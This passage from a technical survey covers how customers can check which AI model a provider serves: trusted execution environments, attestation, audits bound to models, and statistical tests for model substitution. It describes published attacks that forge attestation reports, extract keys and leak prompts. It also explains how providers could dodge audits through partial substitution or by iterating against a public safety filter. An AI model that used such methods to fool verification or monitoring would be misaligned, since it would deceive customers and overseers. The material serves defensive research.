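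Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents early research, not a service customers can use. A small loader handles decrypted data, while most of the server software stays outside the protected area and can change often. A key server releases decryption keys only after checking the loader's attestation. The loader runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which signs code only after several engineers have reviewed it. Anthropic could therefore replace those programs without changing the loader's measurement, so an outsider who had read all of the loader's code would still rely on Anthropic's reviewers. The company is considering letting other organisations check the code and run their own key servers, which would reduce that reliance.

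Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that OpenAI later began piloting a similar service with a small group of business customers, on 25 November 2026.

### What Meta's measurement left out

The audit of Meta's system shows how a genuine report can mislead even when the processor works perfectly. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 findings from 12 weeks of work, eight of them of high severity. Four of the problems concerned the attestation itself:

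| Problem | What it made possible | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The server read a settings file after the measurement | An insider could have made the server load extra code | The server accepts only safe characters and rejects dangerous settings |
| The measurement did not cover the tables that describe the machine's hardware | The host could have invented devices with access to protected memory | A new start-up program checks the tables, and any tampering changes the measurement |
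| The app accepted the firmware's own statement of its version | Old, compromised firmware could have passed as new | The app checks the version in a certificate that AMD signs |
| The report contained no fresh value from the user's app | An attacker who broke into one TEE could have reused its report and keys indefinitely | Each report includes a random number from the user's connection |

In the first two cases, an honest server and a tampered one would have produced the same measurement, so a passed check would have provided almost no evidence against tampering by an attacker who knew of the gap (a likelihood ratio of about 1). In the third, the attestation itself relied on self-attestation, because the firmware under suspicion supplied its own version number.

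Before the launch, Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partly. It chose not to fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity. Trail of Bits attributes the problems to the way Meta had built the system, not to TEEs as such, and expects other companies to make the same mistakes. It recommends testing what happens when components misbehave or receive malicious input, which would have exposed many of the problems.

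Some inputs are hard to measure because they change with every request. In Bicakci's design for grant evaluation, software outside the TEE removes hidden text and metadata from each proposal before the model reads it. The record contains hashes of the original file and the cleaned version, but an auditor cannot tell from these hashes whether the software also removed a paragraph that would have helped the applicant. To check, the auditor would have to clean the original again and compare the results.

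### A safety filter that can prove it ran

Jin and colleagues built a system for a problem much like that of the customer who was promised a safety filter. A developer offers an AI agent online and claims to run a well-known public filter on it. Users cannot see whether the filter is running, and the developer does not want to reveal the agent's instructions.

The developer puts the filter inside an open-source wrapper program and loads the wrapper into a TEE, which measures it. The wrapper loads the private agent only after this measurement. Everything the agent receives or produces, including its requests to other tools, passes through the wrapper. With each reply, the user can get a report containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the exchange. The user can build the wrapper from its public source to find the expected measurement, and check the report without contacting the developer.

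The researchers tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They altered one line of the filter's code in 10 trials, one byte of the report in 100 and the reply in another 100. The check detected every change. These were the easiest kinds of tampering to detect because any working hash or signature would expose them. The trials therefore mainly show that the researchers had assembled the parts correctly.

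Running the agent in the TEE increased response times by 34% on average, with a range of 25% to 38% depending on the task. With one set of prompts, replies took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Producing a report took another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took about 0.005 seconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary machine that could run the same agent. Over a 30-day month, that is about $138 instead of $7.50. Most of the difference arose because a Nitro Enclave needs a larger machine to hold its whole operating system and software in memory. The extra $130 a month would probably bother a hobbyist, though it might not bother a business.

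### Why the proof is not proof of safety

The filter, Llama Guard 3, was not very good at its job. It caught 54% of the unsafe content in the test (its recall), and 59% of what it flagged as unsafe really was (its precision). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 ÷ (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56

A perfect filter would score 1. At this recall, 46 of every 100 unsafe messages would get past the filter, and the developer could supply valid proof that the filter had checked each one.

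Users can verify the filter only if its code is public, but a dishonest developer can then try different wordings against it in private until something harmful gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its readers while presenting a valid proof. They conclude that their system "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". Because few users can judge a filter's quality from its code, they suggest that users insist on filters that the research community has tested and recommended.

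The agent may also be able to tamper with the filter. The TEE does not measure the agent, and if a flaw in the wrapper lets the agent run commands, the agent could switch the filter off after it has loaded, and the measurement would not change. Jin and colleagues propose accepting only agents that consist of written instructions, with no code of their own.

The TEE did not contain the filter's weights either. The wrapper sent text to Llama Guard through OpenRouter, a forwarding service, and the agent relied on GPT-5.1, which also ran elsewhere. The public code shows which service the wrapper contacts, and the wrapper can check that it has reached the real one, but neither can show which weights produced the result. If the company hosting Llama Guard substituted a weaker filter, the user would receive the same proof. To rule this out, someone would have to run the filter's model in a TEE as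 well and include its hash in a report.

The demonstration on Telegram, a messaging app, had a further gap of its own because the report covered only the agent's reply, not the user's question. When a user asked whether to put $20,000 into a new cryptocurrency, the agent replied "No." and attached a report. A dishonest developer could have displayed the same reply and report under a different question.

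### Attaching a test result to a model

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use TEEs to connect the result of a safety test to the model that later answers users. The developer does not have to show anyone the weights, and the auditor does not have to show the developer the test questions, which might otherwise end up in the model's training data. The procedure has three stages:

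1. If the model is too large for the TEE, the developer can compress it inside one. A report links the hash of the original to the hash of the smaller copy.
2. The developer and the auditor each send encrypted files to a TEE, which runs the test. A report links the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to the result, and goes into a public log.
3. When a user sends a prompt, the TEE hashes the model it has loaded and stops if this is not the audited one. Otherwise, it returns the reply with a report that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the test result.

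Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Nitro Enclaves, which cannot use GPUs, with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 that has eight billion parameters:

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Processor with a TEE | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Processor without a TEE | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU without a TEE | 202 | $0.12 |

Doing the work in the TEE cost 2.2 times as much as on the same number of ordinary processor cores, and about 48 times as much as on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost gap between the GPU and a processor without a TEE. A 500-token reply would take about four and a half minutes in the TEE and two and a half seconds on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with their own protection to reduce the overhead to around five times, but they did not test any.

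The first stage creates its own risk, because a developer can test the compressed copy and then serve the full model based on that result. The report shows that one model came from the other, but the two can behave differently. In this trial, the compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge and the full model scored 58.9%. Customers should therefore ask for a test of the exact copy that answers their queries.

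Keeping the questions secret also prevents users from judging for themselves whether the test was any good. They have to trust the auditor, or a regulator who has seen the questions. They must also trust the TEE's maker. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that users can choose which maker to trust. But then a flaw in any one maker's hardware could expose the weights and the questions.

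Other researchers have applied the idea beyond safety tests. Jin and colleagues cite Laminator (2024) and PAL*M (2026), the latter designed for large generative models. Both produce signed "property cards" that record how well a model performed. They also cite a 2022 design that does the same for fairness.

Schnabl and colleagues imagine the operator of a self-driving car using such a record in court to show that the model driving at the time of an accident was the one that passed its audit. The court would still have to decide whether the audit had tested for the situation that caused the accident.

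## When an attestation report can be forged or misdirected

Customers accept an attestation report because it is signed with a key that the chip maker vouches for. They can't see the server, so the signature is their only evidence that protected hardware produced the report. Anyone who copies the key out of a chip can write a report with whatever measurement, random number and hash the customer expects, sign it on an ordinary computer, and pass all the customer's checks. Until the chip maker revokes the key and the customer's software receives the revocation, passing the checks doesn't help the customer distinguish a genuine report from one forged with that key.

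A customer usually doesn't know which chips a company owns, so the customer's software accepts a report from any genuine chip of the right type. A dishonest company could therefore buy one machine, extract its key and use it to sign reports for any number of unprotected servers.

### Keys from fully updated machines

In October 2025, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) showed that attestation reports could be forged using an interposer built for under $1,000 from second-hand parts. An interposer sits between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, and an operator has both.

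Processors with a TEE encrypt data before writing it to memory, but current server chips do this deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. Suppose a program writes either "yes" or "no" to one address. Someone who has seen the encrypted form of each can recognise the answer without decrypting it.

The researchers extracted the key that an Intel processor uses to certify its other attestation keys. Intel's attestation system gave the attacked machines its fully trusted status, "UpToDate", so a customer could not have rejected them for missing a security update. With the key, the researchers could sign any report for Intel's two TEE technologies, SGX and TDX, without running anything in a TEE.

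The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI software with no protection, by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer as their own. Customers rely on the processor's report to know that a trustworthy program checked the GPU. Once the researchers could forge that report, the GPU's own report no longer showed where the work was taking place.

The researchers extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest processors, but they did not report extracting the key that signs AMD's attestation reports.

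Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared shortly before TEE.fail. The same researchers created WireTap and extended it into TEE.fail, while a different group created Battering RAM. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* notes that both earlier attacks worked only on older DDR4 memory, whereas TEE.fail works on DDR5, which the latest TEEs use. WireTap and TEE.fail read memory traffic, while Battering RAM makes several addresses point to the same memory location. According to Red Hot Cyber, Battering RAM also yielded a platform key on Intel and let fake virtual machines pass remote checks on AMD.

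### Forged reports without physical access

In 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published attacks on AMD's TEE, SEV-SNP, that require only control of the host's software. In *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026), the attacker controls the hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines on a server, and the firmware that starts the server. AMD tells customers they don't need to trust the hypervisor or this firmware.

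A small security processor inside AMD's chips sets up the protection for virtual machines and signs their attestation reports. As the server starts, this processor writes a table of the memory the host may not access. Schlüter and colleagues found that malicious firmware could misroute those writes, so the table wasn't filled in correctly. The host could then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation report.

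The attack in *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) required control of only the hypervisor. It made the security processor work with outdated copies of data, which let the host alter the processor's records about a virtual machine and turn on debugging after the machine had passed attestation. In *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, AMD rates the flaw 4.0 out of 10 for severity and says that exploiting it requires precise timing, but Schlüter and Shinde report that their attack succeeded every time. A third attack, described in *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), also forged attestations using software alone.

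AMD accepted that these flaws were its responsibility. It released firmware fixes for Fabricked and Staleus on its main server processors in November and December 2025, months before it published details. But a dishonest operator can keep the old firmware, so the fix protects customers only if their software requires it. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the lowest security version that customers should accept in a report, such as 5 for EPYC 9005 processors. Attestation keys change with each security update (Sakurai, *TEE Anchor*, 2026), so a forged report from an unpatched machine should still reveal the old version, whereas TEE.fail gave customers no such clue.

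### Prompts that leak from a genuine TEE

A TEE can also leak secrets even when its attestation report is accurate. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) assumes a malicious cloud operator who controls the host software on an Intel TDX server but does not open the machine. Because the protected virtual machine shares the processor's caches with the host, the operator can work out which parts of memory the virtual machine is using.

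Before a language model processes a prompt, a tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a table. Hornetz and colleagues reconstructed users' prompts from the pattern of these lookups. The lookups happen on the CPU, so protecting the GPU doesn't prevent the leak.

This attack is mainly a problem for services that use TEEs to promise privacy. It does not forge a report or swap the model, so it does not directly weaken the evidence about which model is answering. The researchers notified Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025. Intel's threat model (its list of the attacks a product is meant to resist) excludes this kind of leak, so the researchers looked for defences that services could adopt themselves. They wrote a tokenizer for Llama 3.2 whose memory use looks the same whatever the prompt, and found the slowdown acceptable. A program inside the virtual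 machine can also watch for the unusual memory activity the attack causes.

### A genuine report on the wrong connection

A customer also has to confirm that a report belongs to the connection in use. Attested TLS is meant to ensure this by building attestation into TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, describes how this failed in Cocos AI, a system for running AI in TEEs. Each report was tied to a temporary key that the server used while opening the connection, but not to the connection itself. An attacker who stole that key could pass on a genuine server's report and receive the customer's data on another machine. According to the NVD, the attacker could get the key through physical access or a side channel, an indirect leak like the one in TDXRay.

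The problem extends well beyond Cocos AI. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses ProVerif, a program that analyses protocols mathematically, to test seven ways of tying a report to a connection while the connection is being opened. None of them prevents the attack. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) explains that the server sends its report before the key that will encrypt the customer's data exists, so the report cannot include anything derived from that key.

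One of the seven methods uses a random number from the user's connection, as Meta did for WhatsApp after its audit. The number shows that a report is new, but not which machine is at the other end of the connection.

Researchers disagree about how easy the attack is. Sakurai argues that in a well-designed system the attacker needs a private key from inside the TEE, and that stealing one generally takes physical access. Sardar and colleagues say the flaw can be exploited without physical access. They also point out that the flaw's severity score of 7.5 is higher than Fabricked's 5.9, and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in the field. The scores are a poor guide, though, since TEE.fail has neither a score nor a CVE number.

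Cocos AI had no patch when the NVD published its entry in March 2026. CVEfeed's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) later listed the affected versions as 0.4.0 up to but not including 0.9.0. In July, Edgeless Systems published a warning about its own product, Contrast, and a draft internet standard was withdrawn.

Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the connection is open, when the report can be tied to the final encryption key. Van Lare, whose employer Anjuna sells a competing design, would instead check each TEE first and give it a secret it needs to open a connection. Both designs would stop an attacker from passing off an honest server's report as their own, but neither would stop one who can forge a report with a stolen attestation key.

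### Should TEEs resist the people who hold them?

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that Intel still considers such physical attacks out of scope after this research. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations because it also considers them out of scope.

The chip makers designed server TEEs for data centres, where they expect the operator to keep intruders away from the machines. A processor also has little control over the memory modules and circuit board around it. Rob Stubbs, a reader of Schneier's blog, argued that defending the whole system would take tamper-resistant casing like that of specialised security hardware, but that TEEs are still valuable against malicious software on the same machine.

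In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) responded to the point about physical access: "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Chuang and colleagues likewise found that many applications use TEEs specifically to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone with a valid report join from anywhere.

Companies' public statements have added to the confusion. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) quotes an Anthropic post saying that a TEE "includes protections against physical attacks" and Meta saying that TEEs protect against "anyone else with physical access to the hardware". Customers who read only these statements would not learn of the exclusion.

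The exclusion matters most when the company under suspicion owns the machines. The company from the earlier examples would need a large cloud provider's help to attach an interposer to rented servers, but it could open servers in its own data centre whenever it liked. In that case, a customer who wants proof that the company has not swapped the model is relying on the TEE to withstand tampering by the people its maker assumed would guard it.

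In August 2026, AMD announced firmware fixes for a physical attack that could let an attacker run code on the security processor, even though it considered the attack out of scope (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, 2026). Intel, however, has indicated that it cannot change its memory encryption with an update, so existing machines will remain vulnerable to interposers.

### Revoking keys

If an attacker has copied a key, the chip maker can revoke it, but somebody first has to discover the theft. The forged reports give no sign of it, and a company that extracted the key from its own machine will not report itself. Sakurai notes that revocation may take time even after someone alerts the chip maker. After the key is revoked, a dishonest company can buy another machine and extract a new one. The chip maker could stop trusting a whole processor model, but then reports from every honest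 operator using that model would also be rejected.

### Vouching for where a machine is

Customers can also accept reports only from machines in places they trust. Each processor has a unique identifier, and the chip maker's certificate ties the attestation key to it. A forged report signed with a key from the attacker's own machine therefore carries that machine's identifier, which won't be on a list of machines in a guarded data centre. Sakurai compares several ways to provide such assurance:

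| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main costs and limits |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A registered cloud provider, with a key certified by AMD | Works only on AMD; intended for cloud providers |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Designed for Intel only |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, using a security chip or a software version of one | Adds about 300–550 milliseconds and the security chip's own weaknesses |
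| Proof of Cloud | Several organisations with a shared register | Costly checks, which can include inspecting machines in person; additions need a majority vote |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that runs its own certificate authority | Adds about 5 milliseconds on Intel; relies on that organisation's physical security |

Sakurai designed TEE Anchor, so the comparison favours it in places. The timings are real measurements, but the Arm version ran only in emulation because no suitable hardware was available. TEE Anchor lets an organisation withdraw its endorsement of a machine without waiting for the chip maker.

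None of these schemes helps if someone extracts a key from a machine on the list. Because this could happen before delivery, Sakurai suggests resetting the relevant secrets when a new machine arrives. The customer also needs an authentic list, and Sardar and colleagues ask how they would get one.

Who vouches for the servers matters most. If the company vouches for servers in its own building, the customer is again relying on self-attestation. A statement from an independent data centre is worth more, particularly if its contract requires it to keep the company's staff away from the machines.

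### Using two makers' hardware

A customer could have the same model run on Intel and AMD hardware and compare the answers, since an attack that works on one may not work on the other. Staleus, for example, does not work on Intel TDX. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking each maker's TEE, and the two chances are independent. The attacker would have to break both to give a false answer undetected, and the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

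These invented figures are optimistic because TEE.fail affected both chipmakers. Running the model twice takes roughly twice the compute, and honest servers may give different answers because of rounding.

Adding a second TEE weakens privacy, because an attacker needs to break only one. With the same figures, the probability of a privacy breach rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the danger on Secret, a blockchain network that gives every machine the same master key. By breaking one machine's TEE, they could get the key for the whole network.

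### Stronger memory encryption

A more lasting remedy is for processors to encrypt the same data differently each time they write it. Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers did this, but Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped it in server chips to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Protecting that much memory the old way would slow the machine considerably. As of 2026, Sakurai does not consider it realistic to wait for a hardware fix.

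Software can provide a partial substitute. A passage quoted in a reader comment on Schneier's post suggests adding a 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of data before encryption, so that repeated values no longer look alike. This would double the memory the data takes up.

### What attestation is worth against each adversary

Customers would still depend on the chip maker even if memory encryption were perfect. Sakurai notes that the maker knows either the attestation key or the secret it is derived from, so it could sign a false report without having to attack anything. This dependence worries governments as well as customers. *Confidential Computing and Digital Sovereignty* (Sardar, 2026) cites Europe's reliance on non-European chip makers.

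| Adversary | What a passed check is worth |
|---|---|
| Remote intruder | Strong evidence, if the customer requires patched firmware, accepts only listed machines and ties the report to the finished connection |
| Cloud employee | Equally strong if the employee cannot reach the machine; weak if the employee can open it unobserved |
| Operator | Weak if it holds the machine; much stronger if an independent data centre guards the machine and vouches for it |
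| Chip maker | No evidence, because the maker could sign a false report |

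## Testing from outside whether the promised model is being served

Customers who have no attestation report, or don't trust the one they have, can still test a service by sending it requests and studying the replies. The usual worry is model substitution, in which a provider bills for one model and answers with another. A reply often includes a field that names the model, but the provider's software can put any name in that field. Asking the model its name is also unreliable, because a dishonest service can easily give the expected answer.

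*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes providers that replace a large model with a smaller one from the same family, a compressed copy, or a model from another developer. Any of these can cost much less to run. A provider may also switch models only when the promised one is overloaded, perhaps without meaning to deceive anyone, but its customers still get a model they did not choose.

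### An audit of unofficial resellers

Many people buy access to language models through resellers because the developer does not sell in their country or charges more than they can pay. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited resellers that do not disclose where their access comes from. To find them, the researchers started with 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 research conferences. Of these, 92 projects called language models over the internet, and 21 of those used such resellers. They then searched GitHub for other code that used the same addresses, repeating the search until they found nothing new. This identified 17 services, which 187 research papers had used.

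They tested three of the 17 services, choosing popular ones that were open to the public and offered many models. Testing eight models at each service gave 24 endpoints, or addresses where a service offers a model. At 11 of the 24 (45.83%), the replies most resembled those of a different model. At another three, they resembled those of the promised model only loosely.

Models were also less accurate through resellers. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service but about 37% through each reseller. On competition mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 percentage points lower at one reseller than at Google. A reseller's price did not predict how much accuracy a customer would lose.

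When Zhang and colleagues tried the fingerprint test on services whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged correct models 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 endpoints serving the promised models would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance does not explain 11 failures. The evidence about which models the resellers used instead is weaker. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 in mathematics. A model that small should have done far worse. In two other cases, the closest match was a larger model from the same family as the promised one, which a reseller trying to save money would have little reason to use.

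By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash's fingerprint was correct at all three resellers, so a customer who checked only the fingerprint would have missed the collapse in accuracy. The researchers suspect that the resellers served the real model but switched off or shortened its reasoning.

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) found substituted models and incorrect bills among ten commercial services that resell several developers' models. They also held 25-turn conversations in which the user stated a preference, changed it midway and asked for it at the end. A service that silently drops old messages to save money is likely to fail this test even if it uses the right model. They used response times only as supporting evidence, because a busy network can also delay a reply.

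### Fingerprint questions

A fingerprint test uses questions that different models tend to answer differently. LLMmap, the test used in the reseller audit, compares a service's replies with stored replies from known models and selects the model with the closest match.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, instead test models with simple choices, such as picking a letter, number or colour. Models asked to choose at random pick some options more often than others, and these preferred options vary from model to model. The researchers ask a trusted service five such questions 1,000 times each, then ask the suspect service the same questions 50 times each.

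Suppose the trusted service picks blue in 700 of 1,000 answers and the suspect one in 20 of 50. A standard chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.000008, the probability of a difference at least this large if both services had the same preferences. Each question gets its own p-value, and the test combines them as follows:

T = average of tan[π(½ − p)] over the questions

combined p = ½ − arctan(T) ÷ π

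If four questions each show nothing (p = 0.5) and a fifth gives p = 0.001, the combined p is about 0.005. One revealing question is therefore enough, even if two models share most of their favourites.

Miao and colleagues tried all 240 pairings of 16 models, and the test clearly separated honest services from substitutes, even within one model family. The 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced. These results are for services that replace the model in every reply.

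### Comparing samples with a trusted copy

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare longer pieces of text. They ask both the service and a trusted copy to continue 25 snippets from Wikipedia, about ten times each, and count the positions at which two continuations have the same token. The difference between the two sources is

D = (average matches within the trusted sample) + (average matches within the service's sample) − 2 × (average matches between the samples)

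If both sources use the same model, continuations from different sources should match about as often as those from the same source, and D should be close to zero. With invented averages of 6, 6 and 5, D is 2. To test whether chance could explain a value that large, the software can shuffle the continuations between the two samples many times and recalculate D each time.

With this many samples, the test typically caught a compressed or otherwise altered model 77.4% of the time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Some differed more than an entirely different model would have. The test doesn't show the cause, which may be compression, changed settings or a mistake.

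### When only some requests are substituted

A provider can make substitution harder to detect by sending only one request in ten to the cheaper model, because an average over all replies then changes very little. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) looks for individual replies that the promised model would have been unlikely to produce.

Their method requires the promised model's weights. The customer runs the model over each reply to find the probability it would have given each token. The surprisal of a token is −log(probability), so unlikely tokens have high values. The score for a reply is

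z = (total surprisal − expected total) ÷ standard deviation

where the expected total and standard deviation are those for text the model writes itself. If the scores followed a bell curve exactly, only about one honest reply in 740 would score above 3.

Honest services also differ in temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. The software therefore picks the temperature at which the scores add up to nearly zero, which removes most of any shift that affects all the replies. It then counts the replies that still score above 3. Mei and colleagues set the limit on this count by generating replies with 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings. Under any of these combinations, honest replies would exceed the limit at most 5% of the time. For a batch of 200 replies, the limit was five to eight high scores, depending on the model and the length of the replies.

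At a 10% substitution rate, about 20 of 200 replies come from the cheaper model. The test detects the substitution only if enough of these look unusual, so a close relative of the promised model is hardest to catch:

| Promised model | Substitute for 10% of requests | Detected, short replies | Detected, long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from another host | 33% | 69% |
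| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

Doubling the sample to 400 requests raised the 33% to 62% and the 69% to 93%, but left the 0% unchanged. At a 5% substitution rate, the test with 200 requests detected the previous release from another host only 9% of the time with short replies and 19% with long ones. The researchers also adapted Gao and colleagues' test and another earlier method, but tried them only on short replies. With 200 requests, neither ever detected the main substitutes at a 10% substitution rate.

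False alarms were rare among the 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues considered honest, with none flagged in more than 6.9% of audits. But they judged honesty largely from the providers' own descriptions and a short check that each endpoint obeyed the temperature setting, so the false-alarm figures partly depend on self-attestation. The substitution was also artificial, since the researchers mixed replies from different models themselves.

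An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. How strongly a pass suggests that a service is honest depends on the suspected substitute. With long replies from Qwen3.8-27B, honest services passed at least 99.8% of the time. A service that used the previous release from another host for a tenth of its replies passed 31% of the time. A pass is therefore about 3.2 times as likely from an honest service as from that one, so a customer who was 50% confident that the service was honest should be about 76% confident after a pass. If the suspected substitute is the same release from the developer's platform, a pass provides no evidence that the service is honest.

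### Why honest services can fail

A provider can change a model's replies without changing its weights. Some providers, including Qwen's developer on its own service, apply penalties that discourage repeated words. When Mei and colleagues did not count these penalties among the legitimate settings, the test flagged the developer in 26.9% of audits with short replies. When they did, the rate was 3.5%. Another provider openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones.

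Choice questions are also sensitive to settings. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, instructions such as answering in lower case made an unchanged DeepSeek model fail the test at least 99% of the time. *AgentProv* (2026) also found that providers' system prompts cause text-based tests to wrongly flag honest services. Its method instead compares which tools models choose for a task, and it distinguished the models in all 630 pairs tested.

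Compression is harder to classify because whether it counts as a breach depends on what the provider promised. It can also be hard to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish text written by full-precision models from text written by their 8-bit copies, but accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing.

Providers can make mistakes too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens, and Claude sometimes answered English questions with Thai or Chinese characters. An outside test might have caught the problem, but a customer who concluded that Anthropic had swapped the model would have been wrong.

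The rounding differences that make training hard to repeat can also change a model's answer, even when the weights and settings are identical. A server usually processes several customers' requests together and chooses its GPU routines based on the number of requests, and different routines may round differently. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only a server's load changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 mathematics problems. The type and number of GPUs can have the same effect (*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, 2026).

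### Recomputing the answer

A customer who has the weights can go further and repeat the computation. This works even though models choose tokens partly at random, because the randomness comes from a seed, a number that determines all the later "random" ones. Many servers add random noise g to the model's score s for each possible token, multiplied by the temperature t, and choose the token with the highest total:

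total = s + t × g

If the provider discloses the seed, the customer can generate the same noise and check each choice. Suppose t is 1 and the customer calculates totals of 5.40 for "river" and 5.39 for "stream". If the service wrote "stream", rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.01, but it almost certainly could not explain the choice of a word with a total of 2.3. Karvonen and colleagues average these gaps over many tokens.

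In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between machines running the promised model. About 300 tokens were enough for almost perfect detection of a model compressed to four bits. Subtler changes, such as compressing only the model's working memory of the conversation, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The check also takes fairly little computing time, because a model can process a finished text three to five times faster than it can write one.

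The customer also needs to know how the provider's software chooses tokens. At temperature zero the choice involves no random noise, so a customer can check an open model today without the provider's help. But a dishonest provider could serve the promised model only for requests at temperature zero, which many ordinary users never make.

Providers could instead send a compressed record of the model's internal activity with each reply. This record can reveal four-bit compression of the model from as few as two tokens and doesn't require a shared seed. However, a provider could write the text with a cheaper model and then run the promised model over it to produce the record. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would cancel the savings, but some might remain, judging by their own figures on processing finished text.

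### Tolerating or removing the differences

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, warns that a dishonest provider could exploit any test's tolerance for small differences to hide messages in the output or run extra computations. Cankaya instead reproduces answers bit for bit, using software that imitates several types of NVIDIA GPU. The auditor doesn't need identical hardware, but does need detailed records of how the provider ran the request. Rounding errors then become evidence of which hardware and software the provider used.

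Providers can also prevent the variation. Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 routines do this by making a result independent of the server's load, but *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the first version cut the amount of text a server could produce by about 61.5%. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for exact repeatability could slow every other request in the same batch, reducing total output by 56%. It proposes generating text at full speed, then checking it and redoing any part that differs.

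By late 2026, servers could produce repeatable results with much less slowdown. Xin and colleagues keep most of the fast routines but stop the server from choosing among them according to load. With their method, each token took 4–17% longer than normal, whereas the repeatable modes built into two popular serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal. Results stay identical only on the same hardware and software version with the same fixed settings, so an outside checker would need all of these. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) removes differences caused by the number of GPUs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a developer building repeatable routines into both training and serving.

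### Where the trusted copy comes from

A customer can make a trusted copy of an open model from its published weights, but for a closed model the trusted copy is usually the developer's own service. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5 resellers with OpenAI and Gemini resellers with Google. Such a comparison is good evidence against a reseller, because the reseller cannot change what OpenAI or Google sends to other customers.

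A match between a reseller's replies and the developer's official ones is no evidence about whether the developer is serving the model it promised. Suppose a developer has a model tested for safety and then serves everyone a compressed version. An honest reseller passes on the compressed version, so its replies match the official ones. They would also match if the developer had changed nothing, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

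Gao and colleagues point out that a customer can use earlier replies from the same service as the reference. This can reveal a change, but not whether the earlier model was the one the developer had evaluated. An outside evaluator could partly solve this by saving a large set of replies during the evaluation, along with the exact settings, so that others could later compare them with the public service's replies. A match would be evidence only for the kinds of request in the saved set.

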